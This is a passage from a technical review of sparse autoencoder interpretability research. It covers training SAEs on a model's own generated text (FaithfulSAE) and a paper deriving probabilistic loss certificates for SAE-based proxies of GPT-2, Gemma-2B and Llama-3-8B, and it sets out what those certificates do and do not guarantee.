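Another approach is to change the text the SAE is trained on. Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulSAE*, suspected that SAEs learn unreliable features when this text is unfamiliar to the model. They therefore trained SAEs on text that each model had generated itself, given only the marker that opens a document. They collected about 100 million tokens for most models.

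They trained each SAE twice from different random starting points, matched the features of the two runs one to one, and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7. For Pythia-2.8B, 29% of features were shared when the SAEs were trained on the model's own text, compared with 13% to 22% when they were trained on three collections of instructions and answers. For Pythia-1.4B, the percentage was only about a tenth of a point higher with the model's own text than with two of the three collections.

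The model's own text did worse against ordinary web text. For four of five models, it gave a lower share of repeated features than either of two web collections, the Pile and FineWeb. Cho and colleagues suggest that web text is varied enough to cover what these models have learned. Their generated text may also have been too narrow, since the first tokens covered less than 15% of the vocabulary in most of the generated collections.

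Other results were more favourable to SAEs trained on the model's own text. Simple classifiers trained on these SAEs' reconstructions did best in 12 of 18 comparisons. In five of seven models, these SAEs also had fewer "fake features", which the researchers define as features active on more than 10% of random token sequences. But a feature that responds to random tokens isn't necessarily spurious, since the model may have its own way of representing nonsense. Such features might help to explain how the model processes a scrambled request for malware.

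Training on a model's own text doesn't seem well suited to unusual inputs in general. A model seldom produces scrambled text on its own, but users can send it some at any time. Lim and colleagues tested this method with transcoders. For GPT-2 small on HaluEval, nComp was 0.740, almost the same as an ordinary transcoder's 0.737, but the change in loss was larger (0.0586 versus 0.0473).

### A certificate for a sparse autoencoder

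All of these tests are run on a sample of text, and they don't show how far the results carry over to other text. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal, 2026) derives a bound, which it calls a certificate, that holds with a stated probability for new text from the same source.

They begin with an SAE-based proxy, which is the original model with one layer's activation replaced by the SAE's reconstruction. They then restrict the proxy to features that appeared in a separate calibration text, and bound the original model's expected loss on new text. This is roundabout, because anyone can measure that loss directly. The idea is that a useful bound is possible only if the proxy preserves enough of the model's predictions.

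The argument has two steps. First, the original's loss can't exceed the proxy's loss by more than the difference between them. Second, the restricted proxy is the same as the full one unless an input needs a feature missing from the calibration text. When that happens, their losses differ by at most the width of the range of possible losses.

That range has to be finite, but ordinary cross-entropy has no upper limit. The researchers therefore average each predicted probability with a uniform guess over the vocabulary. For Llama-3-8B, the smoothed loss is always between about 1 and 18 bits per token, so the range is 16.97 bits wide.

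The theorem states that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$R(M) \le \hat{R}(h) + \hat{\epsilon} + w\,\hat{\eta} + 2w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(3/\delta)}{2N}} + w\sqrt{\frac{\ln(6/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's expected loss, $\hat{R}(h)$ is the restricted proxy's measured loss, and $\hat{\epsilon}$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original and the full proxy. $\hat{\eta}$ is the fraction of inputs that need a missing feature, and $w$ is the width of the loss range. The last two terms allow for the chance that the $N$ test passages are unrepresentative. They come from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a random sample's average of a bounded quantity is likely to be from the true average.

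The theorem has three main assumptions. The model and SAE must be fixed in advance, the calibration text must be separate from the test passages, and the test passages must be drawn independently at random from the same distribution as the text the certificate will cover.

The calculation is short. With an SAE at layer 30 of Llama-3-8B, 10,000 test passages and $\delta = 0.05$, it gives:

| Part of the bound | Bits per token |
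|---|---|
| Restricted proxy's loss | 6.206 |
| Average difference in loss | 0.915 |
| Missing features (16.97 × 0.0029) | 0.049 |
| Allowances for sampling | 0.748 |
| Total | 7.918 |

### How tight the bound is

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal call a certificate non-vacuous if it is lower than the loss of a uniform guess over the vocabulary. They obtained non-vacuous certificates for three models. The table also shows the bound from applying Hoeffding's inequality to the original model, without an SAE. All losses are in bits per token.

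| Model | Passages | Measured loss | Direct bound | Bound through the SAE | Uniform guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 2,000 | 7.19 | 7.62 | 9.18 | 15.62 |
| Gemma-2B | 3,008 | 5.94 | 6.34 | 8.34 | 17.97 |
| Llama-3-8B | 5,008 | 5.30 | 5.59 | 8.24 | 16.97 |

The direct bound is always tighter, as the researchers expected. They also give a stricter version that allows for every possible set of features of the same size. Ordinary use doesn't require this version, which is much looser, at 14 to 17 bits for the same passages.

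Beating a uniform guess is a very low standard. If the SAE adds the same amount $g$ to the loss on every passage, $g$ enters the bound twice, once in the proxy's loss and once in the difference. With unlimited data and no missing features, the bound would equal the original model's loss plus $2g$. For Llama-3-8B, $g$ could be as high as 5.8 bits before the bound reached 16.97 bits, the loss of a uniform guess. Adding 5.8 bits divides the geometric mean of the correct token's smoothed probability by more than 50.

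Results from different layers of Llama-3-8B show how little a non-vacuous certificate guarantees.

| Layer | Average difference in loss | Top-1 agreement | Bound with unlimited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10.42 | 0.8% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 6.84 | 14.7% | 19.32 |
| 20 | 3.45 | 36.2% | 12.52 |
| 30 | 0.92 | 67.0% | 7.17 |

The layer 20 proxy's top token differs from the original model's on almost two thirds of tokens, but the proxy still qualifies for a certificate. At layer 30, the top token differs on a third. With the layer 30 SAE in place, accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, was 58.2%, compared with 63.4% for the original model.

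The failures in early layers may not be due entirely to the SAEs. Their developers trained them to use 192 active features, but the researchers kept only 64 so that all the models in the study would have the same number. At layer 30, the stricter certificate needed about 5,000 passages with 64 features but only about 1,000 with 128. Errors in early layers also pass through more of the network, and the researchers found that those layers amplified them more. In GPT-2 small, the bound hardly depended on the layer.

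The term for missing features can also be far too pessimistic, because it adds the full 16.97 bits whenever an input needs a missing feature, even if removing that feature makes almost no difference. In one test, the researchers removed every feature that had appeared fewer than 50 times in the calibration text. The fraction of inputs that needed a missing feature rose to 89%, which raised the bound to 22.9 bits, but the restricted proxy's measured loss rose by only 0.0001 bits.

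Hoeffding's inequality, which the proof uses, is more useful than the certificate itself because it also applies to the difference between the two models' losses. For the layer-30 SAE, it shows with 95% confidence that the average difference on new passages is at most about 1.15 bits. This bound concerns the SAE's errors, whereas the certificate mixes them with the difficulty of the text.

### What the certificate covers

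The certificates above cover passages of 32 tokens drawn at random from C4, a collection of English web text. They bound an average, so they don't guarantee anything about a single prompt. A kind of passage that makes up one in 100,000 passages in C4 would be missing from a random sample of 10,000 about 90% of the time. The certificates also don't cover prompts someone has chosen to cause trouble, because those aren't random draws from web text.

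To study unusual text, the researchers calculated new bounds from 70,000 corrupted passages, keeping the features found in clean text. The bounds were still non-vacuous when 15% of tokens were replaced with random ones, but became vacuous when every token was random. The second result is uninformative about the SAEs because no model can predict uniformly random tokens better than a uniform guess, so even a perfect SAE would have received a vacuous certificate. Comparing the two models' losses on the same random text would have been a better test.

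Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to predictions and say that the certificate doesn't establish whether features are interpretable or have the right causal role. They found that randomly reassigning the activations to other features made the reconstruction much worse, so the match between activations and decoder vectors matters. But they point out that this would also be true of a dictionary whose features nobody could interpret.

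Like other scores on unaltered text, the certificate doesn't test whether the replacement model uses the same mechanism as the original. The proof applies to any two models with bounded losses, so it would work equally well for the "Paris" transcoder.

Researchers could use the same statistics to test perturbed activations. They would choose a distribution of perturbations in advance, draw some at random, apply each to both models and score the difference in outputs on a scale with a fixed maximum. Hoeffding's inequality would bound the average disagreement over that distribution. It wouldn't bound the worst case, so a search like the one Bushnaq and colleagues used on VPD could still find perturbations on which the two models disagree badly.
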